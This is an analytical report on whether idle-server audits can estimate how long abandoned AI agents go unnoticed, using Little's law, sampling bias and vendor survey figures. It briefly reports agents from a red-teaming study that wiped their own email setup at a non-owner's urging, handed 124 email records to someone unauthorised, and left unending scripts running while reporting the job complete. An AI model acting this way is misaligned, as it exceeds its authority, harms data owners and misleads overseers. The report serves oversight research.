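# Whether idle-server statistics predict how long abandoned AI agents go unnoticed

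## What an abandoned agent is, and what counts as noticing one

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan and carry out a task over many steps. It might sort email, edit files, place orders or start other programs. Some agents stop when they finish the task. Others run for weeks or months on a machine that is always on, and can keep running after whoever set them up has stopped paying attention. An abandoned agent is one that can still act, though no one directs it or is responsible for it any more. Its operator is the person or organisation that started it and was responsible for it.

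There is little direct evidence on how long abandoned agents go unnoticed. Two well-known audits of company data centres found about thirty percent of servers running without doing useful work, and companies that lose track of whole machines may lose track of agents too. Whether the comparison holds depends on what an agent needs to keep running and on what "unnoticed" means.

### The parts of a running agent

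OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, is a convenient example. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up a handful of OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had five parts.

The first part of an agent is the program, which keeps the agent's instructions and memory in text files. Whenever something wakes the agent, the program sends those files and any new message to a language model. The model returns text that includes commands, and the program executes them, sends back the results and repeats the process until nothing is left to do. The second part is the model, which usually runs on another company's computers and is reached over the network. Shapira and colleagues used Claude Opus for some agents and Kimi K2.5 for others. The third part is the host, the machine the program runs on.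 In their study, each agent had a rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage that ran day and night. The fourth part is the agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it into email and chat accounts. The last is the payment method that someone has provided for the host and the model.

If any part fails, the agent stops. Payment is the easiest to follow. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, new customers buy credit in advance, and automatic top-ups are on by default. If a top-up charge fails, OpenAI sends an email, which an absent operator will not read, and model calls stop soon after the balance runs out. This is a silent end, in which an abandoned agent stops before anyone notices it. Expired credentials or a retired model can have the same effect. With top-ups off, a single purchase can keep the agent running for at most about a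 year, because credits expire after twelve months. With top-ups on, the agent can continue for as long as the card works.

An agent also needs something to wake it when no person is writing to it. OpenClaw has a periodic check (every 30 minutes by default) and scheduled jobs that run at set times, which in principle let an agent carry on indefinitely. But the agents that Shapira and colleagues watched rarely scheduled work unless their owners told them to, and mostly came back for instructions. This is some evidence against assuming that abandoned agents keep working, though it comes from a few agents on early software whose scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade partway through. The same agents also left things running that nobody had meant to be permanent. When asked to keep an eye on a file, one of them started two background scripts with no end condition and reported the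 job complete.

### How an agent loses its operator

Suppose a buyer at a company sets up an agent that reads supplier invoices every morning and writes to the supplier when one does not match the order. She then takes a job elsewhere, and the company closes her account. If the agent has its own identity and permissions, it can still do everything it could before she left.

Microsoft, whose software many companies use to manage staff accounts, distinguishes an agent's owners, who have technical control of it, from its sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs it. When a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. Unless the company has configured notifications, nobody tells the manager, so the records may name a responsible person who does not know the agent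 exists. In that case the agent is abandoned under the definition used here, because the manager cannot direct it or answer for it. The owner field doesn't guarantee a responsible person either, because Microsoft also allows a software account to be an owner.

Sometimes the owner's departure also stops the automation. Staff can use Microsoft's Power Automate to build automated sequences of steps, called flows. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* says that a flow with no valid owner can fail if its connections depend on the departed person's account. So the buyer's agent might run for years or stop in the same month, depending on whose credentials she gave it.

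A hobbyist who loses interest presents a different difficulty, because there is no leaving date. The agent stays on a rented machine, the rent is still charged to a card, and the hobbyist checks on the agent weekly, then monthly, then not at all. Measuring how long it has been abandoned requires choosing a start date.

When an owner dies, the date of abandonment is clear, but there may be nobody left who knows there is an agent to switch off. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents that run on a blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers, and pay their own running costs from a digital wallet. Such an agent freezes when the wallet is empty and revives if anyone refills it. They argue that when the owner dies or loses the keys, monitoring and correction end while the agent keeps running, so any drift in its behaviour goes undetected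 and builds up. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and it documents no case of a dead person's agent, though the mechanism seems sound enough without one.

Agents can also create work that nobody inherits. tianpan.co's blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) compares recurring jobs that employees and agents add to a company's machines. When an employee who added a job leaves, a manager takes over her open tasks, colleagues take over her on-call duty, and somebody eventually comes across the job. When an agent adds a job, its session ends seconds later and there is no such chain of people. The post offers an argument without counts, but the problem it describes would not show up in a server inventory.

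Other writers use narrower terms. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) defines "ownerless" agents as those whose creators have left the organisation. FSI-AgentGov's *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, part of a governance framework that relies on financial regulation, regards that definition as narrow and uses a separate term, "orphaned". If the buyer had merely moved to another department and forgotten her agent, it would be abandoned in the sense used here but not ownerless in Microsoft's.

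Abandonment is also separate from misbehaviour, since an abandoned agent may do its job flawlessly and an agent can do damage while its operator is present. In one case that Shapira and colleagues report, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to protect a secret, and it wiped its own email set-up to do so. In another, an agent gave 124 email records to someone with no right to them. These agents had owners throughout, which affected how quickly people reacted. The first agent's owner found the supposedly deleted message still in the mailbox and reinstalled the mail software himself. One owner shut an agent down because it seemed to be in an endless loop, when in fact a person was prompting it. An abandoned agent gets no such attention, so somebody else has to come across it.

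### Dormant, quiet and busy agents

What people can notice depends on how active the agent is. A dormant agent is enabled but no longer runs. An example would be a question-answering assistant that a team built for a project and stopped using when it ended. The agent keeps its permissions but doesn't use them. Microsoft lets administrators set how long an inactive agent persists before it is automatically deactivated.

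A quiet agent costs little to run and has few outside effects. OpenClaw's periodic check is an example. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates one such check, and a check that finds nothing to report can finish without sending a message. In the version OpenClaw documented in April 2026, a check still ran even if it had nowhere to deliver its message. At one check every half hour, an agent could run 48 times a day, or about 17,500 times a year, without messaging anyone.

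A busy agent spends, writes or changes things often. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and spawn successors. Such an agent's activity appears in other people's accounts and feeds every day.

A single setting can move an agent from one category to another. By OpenClaw's estimate, a check uses roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use) if it resends the whole conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts fresh. At 48 checks a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens against at most 240,000. An operator may notice the first amount on a bill but probably not the second. If the operator leaves an explicitly empty checklist, the program skips the checks and the agent is dormant.

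### Five stages of discovery

The question "How long did the invoice agent go unnoticed?" has several answers. The dates below are invented, and the buyer leaves on 1 March.

| Stage | What happens | Days since 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | The agent writes its first log entry that morning | 0 |
| Someone sees it | On 10 April a supplier's clerk gets a query from the agent and answers it | 40 |
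| Someone recognises an agent with nobody in charge | On 20 July a new buyer asks who sends the queries and finds that no one does | 141 |
| Someone traces it to an operator or host | On 27 July the IT department finds the machine and the former employee | 148 |
| Someone stops it | On 3 August an administrator blocks it | 155 |

A security analyst could fairly say that the agent was visible in the logs from the first day. The supplier saw it after 40 days but had no reason to find it unusual. The company took 141 days to understand what it had. From here on, "noticed" means this third stage, when someone has recognised that an agent is running without anyone in charge. Neither the log entry nor the clerk's email counts.

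The stages can come at a different pace, and some may never come. An administrator can go straight to recognition by searching Power Automate's list of flows for blank owners. But someone with sufficient privileges has to decide to look, and the search will miss an agent whose sponsorship has silently passed to a manager. Once an ownerless agent is found, Microsoft lets administrators block it, delete it or, for agents from two of its building tools, assign a new owner. Assigning a new owner ends the abandonment but doesn't stop the agent. Blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry takes effect only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. With Hu and Fangting's blockchain agents, heirs could recognise the situation within a day of the funeral and still be unable to reach the last stage, because the infrastructure has no off switch.

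### The notice rate

The notice rate is the chance per month that someone notices an abandoned agent that has so far gone unnoticed. It gives a single number for comparing agents with servers, or one class of agent with another.

Suppose a hundred agents are abandoned on the same day, and each month people notice 10 percent of those still unnoticed. They notice ten in the first month, nine in the second and about eight in the third. About 53 are still unnoticed after six months, 28 after a year and 8 after two years. The average wait is the sum of the shares still unnoticed at the start of each month, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 1/0.1, or ten months. For any constant rate, the average wait in months is one divided by the monthly rate, so a rate of 2 percent would mean fifty months.

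Half of the agents are noticed within the first seven months, well before the ten-month average, because a few very long cases pull the average up. The ten-month figure also assumes that nothing else ends an agent first, but some agents will end silently without anyone ever noticing them. For convenience, it assumes a constant rate of noticing too. If some agents are more conspicuous than others, they are noticed first, so the rate among those that remain probably falls with time.

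### The inference from idle servers

A defender of the server comparison would argue that abandoned agents are at least as easy to lose track of as servers. A server is a physical object with a purchase record, a place in a rack and a draw on the electricity supply, and companies employ people to keep track of such things. Even so, companies leave comatose servers running, meaning servers that are switched on but have done no useful work for at least six months. An agent has no physical presence. Anyone with a payment card can start one in an afternoon, in a department that never tells IT, and tianpan.co points out that no one is in line to take over what an agent sets up. On this argument, the notice rate for agents should be no higher than for servers, and waits of many months or years should be common.

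This argument is reasonable and may well be right for some agents, but it depends on several assumptions. The idle servers must have gone unnoticed, though staff may have known about some of them and left them on because switching them off wasn't worth the trouble. Abandoned agents must be no more noticeable than idle machines, which is plausible for a dormant assistant but much less so for an agent that writes to suppliers. Agents must also be able to keep running as long as idle servers do, even though they need a working payment card, valid credentials and a model that the provider still offers, while a comatose server needs little beyond electricity. Finally, the share of servers found idle on one occasion must be converted into a length of time, which requires knowing how fast more servers become idle.

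## What idle-server studies can and cannot say about time

The thirty percent figure is the share of company servers that had done nothing for six months. The auditors did not report when each idle server stopped being useful, how long it kept running afterwards or how often servers fell idle.

### The two audits

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis did both audits. Their data came from TSO Logic, which sells software for finding wasted server capacity. *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) covers nearly 4,000 physical servers at five sites in 2014. Thirty percent were comatose, meaning they had delivered no information or computing for six months or more. Earlier estimates by the consultancy McKinsey and by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory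 body, had also put the share at up to 30 percent. Koomey and Taylor applied their own figure to all servers and estimated that 3.6 million were comatose in the United States and 10 million worldwide.

The follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), covered seven new sites and four of the original five. The fifth would not release its data again. The 2015 data covered more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical server can run many of them.

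| Sample | Comatose share |
|---|---|
| Five original sites, 2014 | 30% |
| The four of these that stayed in the study, 2014 | 34% |
| The same four, 2015, after their owners saw the data | 8% |
| Seven new sites, 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines, 2015 | about 30% |

Koomey and Taylor's headline figure in 2017 was that 25 percent of physical servers were comatose. They combined 2014 results for the original sites with 2015 results for the new ones to estimate the rate at companies that had not yet tackled the problem. About 20 percent of the servers actually running in 2015 were comatose. So "thirty percent in two audits" is right only if the second thirty refers to virtual machines.

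TSO Logic's software sampled each machine every five minutes for signs of network, user, processor, connection or memory activity, and grouped the readings into quarter-hours. A server with activity in at least 5 percent of the quarter-hours counted as active, and one with none counted as comatose. Koomey and Taylor call the servers in between "idle", but this report uses the word for any server that is switched on and doing no useful work, for however long.

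Any machine that is switched on uses some processor time and memory, so the software presumably ignored a background level, which Koomey and Taylor do not specify. They also say the six-month period had 5,760 quarter-hours, but six months contain about 17,500. The smaller number equals 60 days of continuous measurement, or 180 days at eight hours a day. If the software took measurements only during office hours, a server that ran the payroll only at night could have been classed as comatose.

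Any test of this kind makes errors in both directions. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017), who built a tool for finding inactive virtual machines at IBM, point out in *iCSI* that virus scans and software updates can make an unused machine look busy. A machine on which someone is editing text shows so little activity that it can look unused.

The choice of sites may also bias the result. The 2014 servers belonged to TSO Logic's customers, who may have bought its software because they had an unusually bad problem or because they were unusually careful, so it is hard to know the direction of the bias. The share of idle servers also varies a lot between sites. The average rises from 30 to 34 percent without the site that dropped out, so that site must have had a lower share than the others, and the rounded sample sizes suggest about 18 percent.

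### From a count to a length of time

Operations researchers have a standard rule for linking a count to a length of time, which Little and Graves (2008) give in *Little's Law* as L = λW. In a steady state, the average number of items present (L) equals the rate at which items arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time an item stays (W). In one of their examples, a wine rack holds 160 bottles on average and its owner buys 96 bottles a year, so a bottle stays for an average of 160/96, or 1.67, years. The owner can calculate this without recording when she drank each bottle.

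Little's law follows from adding up one total in two ways. Suppose a data centre's staff count the idle servers every month for many years and add up the counts. The total, in server-months, equals the average count (L) times the number of months. They could get the same total by adding up how many months each server stayed idle, which gives the number of servers that fell idle times the average stay (W). Setting the two equal and dividing by the number of months gives L = λW, where λ is the average number of servers that fall idle per month. Servers already idle when the counting began, or still idle when it stopped, cause a small error, which shrinks as the record gets longer. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, dates his original proof to 1961.

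For idle servers, an arrival is a server falling idle, and a departure is someone switching it off or putting it back to work. Suppose 300 of a data centre's 1,000 servers are idle. If 25 servers fall idle each month, servers stay idle for 12 months on average. If 6 fall idle each month, the average is 50 months. An auditor who visits once sees 300 idle servers in either case.

Medical researchers use the same division to estimate how long a cancer can be detected before it causes symptoms. Eight of the studies covered in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* divide the prevalence of undetected cancers by the rate of new cases. They take that rate from patients who fall ill and assume that undetected cancers arise at the same rate. Koomey and Taylor had no comparable rate for servers.

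The law also assumes a steady state. Suppose a company moves its applications to a cloud provider one summer and leaves 300 old servers running. The following spring, an auditor finds thirty percent of its servers comatose, and no more are falling idle. Dividing 300 by the current arrival rate of zero would give an infinite idle time, although the servers have been idle for only about eight months. The 2014 count also includes servers that nobody will ever use because their owners bought far too many. Their idle time began when they were plugged in, so the relevant arrival rate is the rate of over-buying.

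### What the six-month window hides

Koomey and Taylor counted only servers that had been idle for at least six months, so their count leaves out servers that had gone idle more recently and any that someone found and switched off within six months.

One can allow for this by assuming a steady state and a constant removal rate, so that a server idle for three years is as likely to be removed next month as one idle for three weeks. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 servers are comatose, meaning idle for at least six months, and that servers stay idle for two years on average. Then 78 percent of newly idle servers are still idle after six months, and because the removal rate is constant, those stay idle for another two years on average. By Little's law, 150 servers must therefore pass the six-month mark each year. Since these are 78 percent of the servers that fell idle, about 193 fall idle each year.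 At any moment, about 385 servers are idle, including the recent ones, and 615 are in use, so about 0.31 servers fall idle each year for every server in use.

The same steps for other averages give the following.

| Average idle life | All idle servers | Servers in use | Falling idle per year | Falling idle per year, per server in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 495 | 505 | 495 | 0.98 |
| 2 years | 385 | 615 | 193 | 0.31 |
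| 4 years | 340 | 660 | 85 | 0.13 |

In general, if c is the comatose share, w the window in years and T the average idle life in years, the last column is

c / (T × (e^(−w/T) − c))

where e^(−w/T) is the share of newly idle servers that last longer than the window. For T = 2 and w = 0.5, that share is 0.779. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.479, doubling gives 0.958, and 0.3 divided by 0.958 is 0.31. If the software in fact watched for only 60 days, the three rates become 0.55, 0.24 and 0.11.

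Every row in the table produces the same audit result. On these assumptions, the average can't be less than about five months, because fewer than 30 percent of servers would pass the six-month mark even if every server in the building were idle. Any average above that is arithmetically possible.

But the top row looks implausible for physical servers. A rate of 0.98 means that the average server is in use for about a year before it falls idle. In Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026), operators' reported replacement cycles ranged from three years or less to six years or more, and it would be odd to keep buying servers on that cycle if most of them fell idle after about a year. So if the steady-state assumption is roughly right, the count favours idle lives of more than a year, which gives the server comparison some support. The replacement cycle also roughly limits how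 long a server can sit idle, provided that whoever replaces the servers knows about the idle ones.

The top row is easier to believe for virtual machines. People can create one in minutes for a test or a training course and forget it the same week, so virtual machines quite likely fall idle at a high rate. Their thirty percent is therefore compatible with shorter idle periods than the thirty percent for physical servers. Agents are closer to virtual machines in this respect.

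The assumption of a constant removal rate is also a weak point, because the count misses machines that someone switches off quickly. If idle life averages three years, about 118 servers must fall idle each year to keep 300 past the six-month mark. If another 118 a year fall idle and someone switches each of them off after about a month, the auditor still finds 300, but the average idle life drops from three years to about a year and a half.

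Counting the same machines with two different windows could help show how long they stay idle. Google's tool for finding idle virtual machines looks back between 1 and 14 days, according to Google Cloud's *Idle VM recommendations overview*. On the assumptions behind the table, a 14-day window would count 48 percent of machines as idle if the average idle life is one year, 38 percent if it is two, and 34 percent if it is four, while a six-month window would count 30 percent in each case. The short window would also include machines that run once a month to produce a report, so the comparison would need some care. Two-week and six-month figures are therefore not directly comparable, and counts of inactive agents will have the same problem.

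The window would matter a great deal for the cloud service at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Over 3,000 users can each run up to five virtual machines in a personal project, often for training, and CERN (2018) reported that people forget to delete them. CERN's *VM Expiration* gives each of these machines a 180-day lease, which the user can renew any number of times. The user gets several reminders before the lease runs out. The system then shuts the machine down and, in the version that CERN described in 2018, deletes it a week later. An automatic check also resets the expiry date if a user has moved it far into the future.

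A machine whose owner has forgotten it can therefore run for at most 180 days, or about 90 on average if people forget at random points in a lease. Koomey and Taylor's test would find almost none of these machines, however many were running on a given day. It would find only machines whose owners kept renewing them without using them, and those owners know that the machines exist. Because leases expire whether or not anyone notices the machine, this system shows how short idle life can be but is a poor guide to how quickly people notice.

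### Why long cases crowd a snapshot

An auditor who visits once is more likely to find a server that stays idle for years than one that stays idle for weeks. Suppose that every month one server goes idle for 2 months and another for 22 months. The average idle period is 12 months. But on any given day the auditor will find 2 of the short cases and 22 of the long ones, and their average idle period is over 20 months.

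Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and it arises whenever researchers survey ongoing cases at a single point in time. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* gives the general formula. The average total stay among the cases present equals the true average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. In the example, the average is 12 months and the standard deviation is 10, so CV² is 100/144, or 0.69, and the formula gives 12 × 1.69, or 20.3 months. If the removal rate is constant, CV is 1, and the cases present last twice as long on average as all cases.

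The effect showed up in *Validation of the prevalence to incidence conversion method for healthcare associated infections*, which compared two ways of measuring infections in long-term care homes. The median duration estimated from a one-off survey was two days longer than the median from following infections over time. Using the longer duration to calculate the rate of new infections gave 0.86 per thousand patient-days, about a quarter of the rate observed directly. Using the shorter duration gave 2.22, about 63 percent of the observed rate. Neither gap was statistically significant because the uncertainty ranges were wide, but the direction is as expected.

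Stories about individual idle servers are therefore a bad guide to the typical case. If servers stay idle for two years on average before removal and the removal rate is constant, the comatose servers that an auditor finds will stay idle for four and a half years on average, counting time before and after the visit. The W in Little's law doesn't have this bias, because it gives equal weight to every server that falls idle. An audit that recorded the date of each server's last useful activity would still help a good deal. If the removal rate is constant and comatose servers had been idle for two and a half years on average by the day of the visit, that would imply a true average of two years. Koomey and Taylor report no such dates.

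### What happened when the owners saw the data

The most informative result about time is the fall in idle servers from 34 to 8 percent at the four sites that stayed in the study. (Taylor's summary, which Koomey quotes, gives the starting figure as 30 percent, but that is the figure for all five sites.) According to Koomey and Taylor, companies removed the servers once they learned from TSO Logic's software how large the problem was.

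If the number of servers had stayed the same, at least 26 of every 34 comatose servers, or 76 percent, would have gone within a year, and more if other servers fell idle in the meantime. A constant removal rate would clear 63 percent of an existing stock in a year if idle life averages one year, 39 percent if it averages two, and 22 percent if it averages four. Some sites added servers, which lowers the comatose share even if none are removed, but only enormous growth could explain much of the drop.

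There was no control group, and companies that install this kind of software are probably more ready to act than most. The seven new sites are a rough substitute. In the same year, 23 percent of their servers were comatose, so an industry-wide improvement doesn't seem to explain a fall to 8 percent. This suggests that how long servers stay idle depends at least as much on whether anyone looks for them as on the servers themselves.

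Staff at those four sites noticed the idle servers all at once, on the day they saw the report, and removal followed over the next year. A constant notice rate fits this pattern badly. If a company audits its machines once a year and the audit catches everything, an abandoned machine goes unnoticed for six months on average and never more than twelve, however obscure it is. If nobody ever audits, it may go unnoticed until someone replaces the hardware.

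Staff probably already knew about some of the idle 34 percent. According to *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, idle servers keep running because no one knows they are unused or because no one wants to risk switching them off. In the second case, someone noticed long ago. The fall to 8 percent doesn't show how many servers kept running for each reason, because the software helps with both. Koomey and Taylor argued in 2015 that operators need to see each server's traffic and user access before they can switch it off safely, and a manager who had suspected a machine for years now had that evidence. The average idle life is therefore an upper limit on the average time a server goes unnoticed, and the gap between them could be large.

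### Later work

No later study seems to have measured idle time directly. Koomey and Taylor planned to sample sites again each year up to 2018, which could have measured it if they had followed individual machines and the owners had not been acting on the results. Kim and colleagues used login history, running programs and network connections to tell active from inactive virtual machines at IBM, with 90 percent accuracy on more than 750 machines. Their tool improves the count of inactive machines, but estimating how long machines stay inactive from that count also requires the rate at which they become inactive.

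Google has published figures on abandoned cloud projects, which are bundles of machines, storage and permissions that a team sets up for some purpose. In *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, Melnyk and Inamov (2021), who were product managers for the tool, say they often came across organisations with thousands of unattended projects. The sports retailer Decathlon deleted its first 775 after a test, and its cloud security officer reported that "no one complained". This suggests that the projects were unused, but Melnyk and Inamov do not say for how long.

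Besides projects with little activity, their tool flags projects with high usage and no active owner, which Koomey and Taylor's test would miss, and recommends that someone reclaim them. Both audits would count a server in that position as active. An abandoned agent that still writes to suppliers every morning is in the same position, so the thirty percent figure contains no information about agents like it.

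## Dormant agents, where the server comparison holds best

An agent that has stopped running, such as a question-answering assistant left over from a finished project, is the closest thing to a comatose server. It no longer sends requests to a language model, so the provider has nothing to bill. On a company-wide agent platform, only its instructions, its list of connected systems and the stored credentials for those systems remain, and they cost next to nothing to keep. The agent sends no messages, so no supplier or colleague has any reason to ask about it.

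A dormant agent may be easier to overlook than a server because it never wears out or needs replacing. To find it, someone has to go through a list of the company's agents and ask who still uses each one. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* quotes Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis Security, a start-up that studied dormant agents in 2026. He said that when an agent falls out of use "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

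A failed payment or a retired model stops a running agent, but a dormant agent has no activity to interrupt. It can stay listed as "enabled" even though it would fail if anyone started it. Some agents that look dormant can therefore no longer act, and they don't count as abandoned in this report.

### Arrakis Security's count

Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 percent had not run in 180 days, counting from each agent's last recorded run. Since 180 days is longer than the study, the 44 percent figure must depend partly on run histories that the customers' systems already held, and any gap in those histories would make an agent look idle.

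The 44 percent is the better counterpart to the server figure because Koomey and Taylor also used a window of about six months. The 76 percent includes some agents that are working as intended. Help Net Security notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. An agent that runs every 91 days spends about a third of its time more than 60 days past its last run, so on any given day about a third of healthy quarterly agents would be counted in the 76 percent and none in the 44 percent.

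The sample has the same weakness as the server audits. Arrakis sells software that finds and monitors a company's agents and can block their actions, and it measured the agents of companies that had bought it. Arrakis has around 20 employees, according to CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed*. A company of that size may have few customers, so thousands of agents could come from a handful of firms with similar habits. Arrakis also benefits if the problem looks large. Still, it counted agents from records of when they ran, which are better evidence than managers' impressions.

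### From two thresholds to a duration

The server audits gave one count at one threshold, which is consistent with almost any idle time. Counts at two thresholds give more information. Suppose there are always 100 enabled agents, and 76 of them have always been idle for more than 60 days. The 44 agents that are past 180 days today were among the 76 that were past 60 days at that point 120 days ago. So 44 of those 76, or 58 percent, stayed idle for another 120 days.

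If idle agents leave at a constant rate, the share still idle after t days is e^(−t/T), where T is the average idle time. So

e^(−120/T) = 44/76 = 0.579

Taking logarithms gives 120/T = 0.5465, so T is about 220 days. At that rate, roughly 13 percent of dormant agents stop being dormant each month.

The number of agents has probably been growing, though. If it doubles every year, the number 120 days ago was 2^(−120/365), or 0.796, times what it is now, and 60.5 agents would have been past the 60-day mark instead of 76. Since 44 of those are still idle, 73 percent would have stayed idle rather than 58 percent, and the average idle time would be about 377 days.

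ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports figures from Salt Security, which sells protection for the interfaces between programs. Salt found infrastructure for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, in 16.7 percent of its customers' systems in January 2026 and 22 percent in August, which is growth of about 60 percent a year. This measures the share of companies with any MCP infrastructure, and the number of agents per company may well have grown faster.

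| Yearly growth | Agents past 60 days, 120 days earlier | Share of these still idle | Average idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 58% | 220 days |
| 60% | 65 | 68% | 306 days |
| Doubling | 60.5 | 73% | 377 days |
| Just over fivefold | 44 | 100% | No limit |

The last row matters most for setting a firm upper limit. Arrakis's two percentages are exactly what one would see if the number of agents grew a little more than fivefold a year and no one ever removed a dormant one. Growth that fast seems unlikely across all companies but is quite possible at a company that only started building agents last year.

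Quarterly agents matter less. If they made up 10 percent of the total, they would add about 3.4 points to the 76 percent. Taking them out raises the no-growth estimate from 220 days to 240.

#### Whether both shares have the same base

Help Net Security gives the 76 percent as a share of enabled agents but doesn't say what the 44 percent is a share of. It might be a share of only the agents already past 60 days, which would make it 33 percent of all enabled agents and lower the no-growth estimate to 146 days.

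Extending the calculation back to zero days helps to decide between the two readings. If T is 146 days, the number of agents idle for any length of time should be 76 × e^(60/146), or about 115 out of every 100, which is impossible. If both shares have the same base, the result is 99.9 out of every 100. The same base is therefore the more likely reading, but even then the model implies that almost no agents are in regular use.

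Dropping the assumption of a constant rate doesn't help much. Under the same-base reading, 32 of every 100 agents had been idle for between 60 and 180 days, or 16 for each 60 days. If agents fall idle at a steady pace, at least 16 more must have been idle for less than 60 days, which leaves at most 8 in regular use. This could be true where any employee can build an agent in minutes. Alternatively, an unusually large number of agents may have fallen idle two to six months before the count, perhaps because several customers ended a round of trials. In that case, fewer than 76 agents were past the 60-day mark 120 days before the count, and the average idle time is longer than 220 days.

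Seven months to a year is therefore a reasonable working estimate of how long an agent stays dormant on average, though it is more likely to be too short than too long. It is within the range that seemed plausible for idle virtual machines and is probably somewhat shorter than the average for physical servers.

#### Idle time and time to notice

An agent can drop out of Arrakis's idle count without anyone noticing that it was abandoned. An automatic rule may deactivate it, or a colleague may use it again. If only one departure in three happens because someone noticed that the agent had no owner and deleted it, the notice rate is about 4.6 percent a month. At that rate, without the other two kinds of departure, an agent would wait an average of 22 months to be noticed, three times the 220 days.

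The opposite error is also possible. An administrator may know that an agent is unused but leave it enabled because deleting it might break something, as happens with idle servers. Arrakis would still count that agent as dormant, although someone noticed it long ago.

### What surveys of unknown agents measure

The best-known survey figure is that 82 percent of organisations have unknown AI agents in their systems. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud and AI security. Token Security commissioned the survey, an online poll of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security sells software that manages agents' identities and maps who owns them, and it presents the results as its own data report in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026).

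The headline of IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) seems looser than the survey question. The article describes the 82 percent as organisations that had discovered unknown agents, and BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* adds that they did so in the past year. An agent is no longer unknown once a company has discovered it. A company that searches carefully is also more likely to report a discovery than one that never looks, so a high figure may partly reflect better searching.

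This also affects how to read the respondents' confidence. Sixty-eight percent of them said they had strong visibility into their agents, and Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* takes the 82 percent as proof that they were wrong. Since the two figures add up to 150 percent, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. But a security team that had just found a dozen forgotten agents with a new discovery tool could honestly give both. Self-reported visibility is still weak evidence. In a separate report, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data-security company Rubrik, said that 80 percent of leaders claimed complete or strong oversight of their agents and that such figures were undoubtedly too high.

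Even an accurate 82 percent would give no duration, because the survey counts companies and doesn't measure how long each agent went unnoticed. Suppose one company loses track of twelve agents a year and finds each after a month, while another loses track of one a year and finds each after three years. Both will discover an unknown agent this year, so both answer yes. By Little's law, the first company has one unnoticed agent on average and the second has three.

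The 82 percent figure also depends on how many agents a company has. If each agent has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming a surprise discovery, a company with 10 agents has about a 10 percent chance of at least one, and a company with 200 has about an 87 percent chance. The figure could therefore rise every year even if no agent became easier to lose.

Other surveys and vendor counts measure different things:

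- Reco (2026), a security company, used data from its own platform to estimate that four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department. Many of these tools may have an employee who uses them every day and would answer for them, so they are unapproved but not abandoned.
- Salt's survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals found that 33 percent had come across an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server, a program that gives agents access to tools or data, in the past year. When Salt included suspected cases, the share was 54 percent.
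- Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31 percent of their agent trials. Cequence sells protection for applications and agents, and ran the survey with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates.

Cequence's 31 percent is a share of the trials that companies started, while Koomey and Taylor's thirty percent is a share of the servers present on the day of the audit, so the two figures have little in common despite being close. Cequence's figure also counts a trial that ended last week the same as one that ended two years ago. Companies that discontinued a trial may have cleaned up after it. Cequence says that many did not and left working credentials behind, but doesn't say how many. Combined with the number of trials started each year, the figure would give a rough upper limit on how many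 agents fall out of use through failed trials.

In Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), 400 IT and security leaders in the United States and Britain put the average time to detect a compromised agent at 14 hours, followed by nearly a week to contain and repair the damage. Akeyless sells identity security for agents. Respondents could only average over compromises they had detected, so any that went undetected for months are missing. A compromised agent is also active, which gives security software a chance to raise an alarm. The 14-hour average is therefore very weak evidence of how long a dormant agent goes unnoticed.

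A better survey would ask each company to pick a few recently discovered agents at random and give three dates for each: when it last ran, when its operator stopped looking after it, and when someone recognised that nobody was in charge of it. This would still miss undiscovered agents, but it would give actual waiting times, which researchers could compare with the estimate from Arrakis's thresholds.

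### Where a dormant agent differs from an idle server

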